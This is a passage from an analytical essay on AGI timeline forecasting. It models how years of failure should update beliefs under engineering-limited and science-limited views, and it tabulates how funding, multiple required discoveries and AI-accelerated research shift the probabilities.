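The combined chance that AGI will arrive soon rises before it falls. Five years without AGI are only weak evidence against the engineering view, because on these numbers the project was more likely than not to take longer. If that view is right, most of the work should be complete by then. Ten years without AGI are strong evidence that the goal was not engineering-limited. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude in year five that AGI is clearly a long way off, or in year fifteen that it must be close.

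The turn comes sooner if the engineering view implies earlier success. With a median of two years instead of six, five years of failure would raise the probability of the science class from 50 to 96 per cent. Confident short forecasts are therefore easier to test than cautious ones. Davidson found a related effect when he assumed a 20 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible. Someone who also gave success a 1 in 10 chance in the first year, starting in 1956, should have raised the probability of impossibility to 67 per cent by 2020. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, that probability should have risen to only 29 per cent, leaving the person slightly more hopeful about AGI by 2036.

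An even mixture has a median of just under ten years, but the middle 80 per cent of its probability runs from about three and a half years to 200. Forecasters who publish full distributions give them a similar shape, with an early peak and a long tail. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, puts the median for transformative AI at 2038 and the middle 80 per cent between 3 and 100 years away. He reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for short forecasts, has a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but still gives a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than about 25 years. Doubt about whether AGI is science-limited or engineering-limited could produce this shape, but so could other kinds of uncertainty. Ord points out that if a forecaster with such a distribution says "four years", most listeners will hear "between three and five".

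### Money, missing discoveries and faster research

The table shows how three changes to the assumptions affect the two cases based on Davidson's formula and the mixture. In the first, extra money cuts the median engineering time from six years to four but increases attempts at discovery by only a quarter, because returns diminish. In the second, science-limited AGI needs two independent discoveries that people can search for at the same time. In the third, AI makes attempts at discovery five times as fast and leaves the engineering time unchanged.

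| | 1956 start, X = 300: ten years after 2026 | End-2020 start, X = 10: ten years after 2026 | Mixture: first five years | Mixture: five years after ten failed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.6% | 40% | 22% | 19% |
| More money | 3.3% | 45% | 39% | 12% |
| Two discoveries needed | 0.07% | 16% | 18% | 13% |
| Attempts five times as fast | 12% | 77% | 35% | 34% |

In the mixture, more funding raises the chance of AGI most in the first five years, and nearly all of that increase comes from the engineering class. But it lowers the chance of later success for a project that hasn't yet built AGI. If a very well-funded project still hasn't succeeded after ten years, lack of money is no longer a good explanation, and the probability that AGI is science-limited rises to 96 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without the extra funding.

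Davidson's figures also suggest that money has a limited effect when the difficulty is unknown. In the version of his model that counts computing power, raising the cost of the largest training run in 2036 from $100 million to $100 billion increased the chance of AGI by that year from 11 to 20 per cent. One reason is that he counted each fixed percentage increase in computing power as one attempt, so each attempt costs more than the last. A laboratory that raises its spending from $1 million to $10 million gains as many attempts as one that goes from $1 billion to $10 billion.

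In the science class, the chance of making the necessary discoveries within five years is 9 per cent if AGI needs one discovery and 0.8 per cent if it needs two. The difference matters less in the mixture, because most of the early probability comes from the engineering class. If there are two possible discoveries and either would be enough, the five-year chance in the science class rises to 17 per cent. A forecaster who counts missing ideas therefore also has to say whether AGI needs all of them or any one of them.

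The science formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that no work remains after the discovery. If a full engineering project with a median length of six years had to follow, the chance of finishing both within five years would be about 1 per cent. The delay might be much shorter for AGI, because laboratories already have the computers on which they would test and use a new idea.

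Faster research affects the science-limited class most. It also makes failure more informative, since ten years at five times the speed are equivalent to fifty at the old speed. The mixture's five-year chance of AGI therefore stays almost level instead of climbing, at 35 per cent in the first five years and 34 per cent in the five years after a decade of failure.

After a one-time fivefold increase, the hazard rate still falls with time. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor objects that such rules treat every attempt alike, even though improving technology presumably makes AGI more likely each year. Ord's mathematics partly answers this objection. If the true rate of discovery grows in proportion to time, or to any fixed power of time, an observer who does not know its scale should still expect a longer wait after a long enough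 run of failures. This no longer holds if the rate grows exponentially.

AI systems doing AI research might produce growth of that kind, at least for a while. Suppose the rate of discovery in the science class starts as before but doubles every two years. The chance of success is then 21 per cent in the first five years, and 76 per cent in the five years after ten failed ones. In the engineering class the figures were 36 and 78 per cent. If AI keeps speeding up discovery at that pace, success on a science-limited AGI would become more likely with every failed year, much as it does in an engineering project. If the speed-up stalls because experiments take months or good ideas remain rare, the hazard rate falls again with each failed year.
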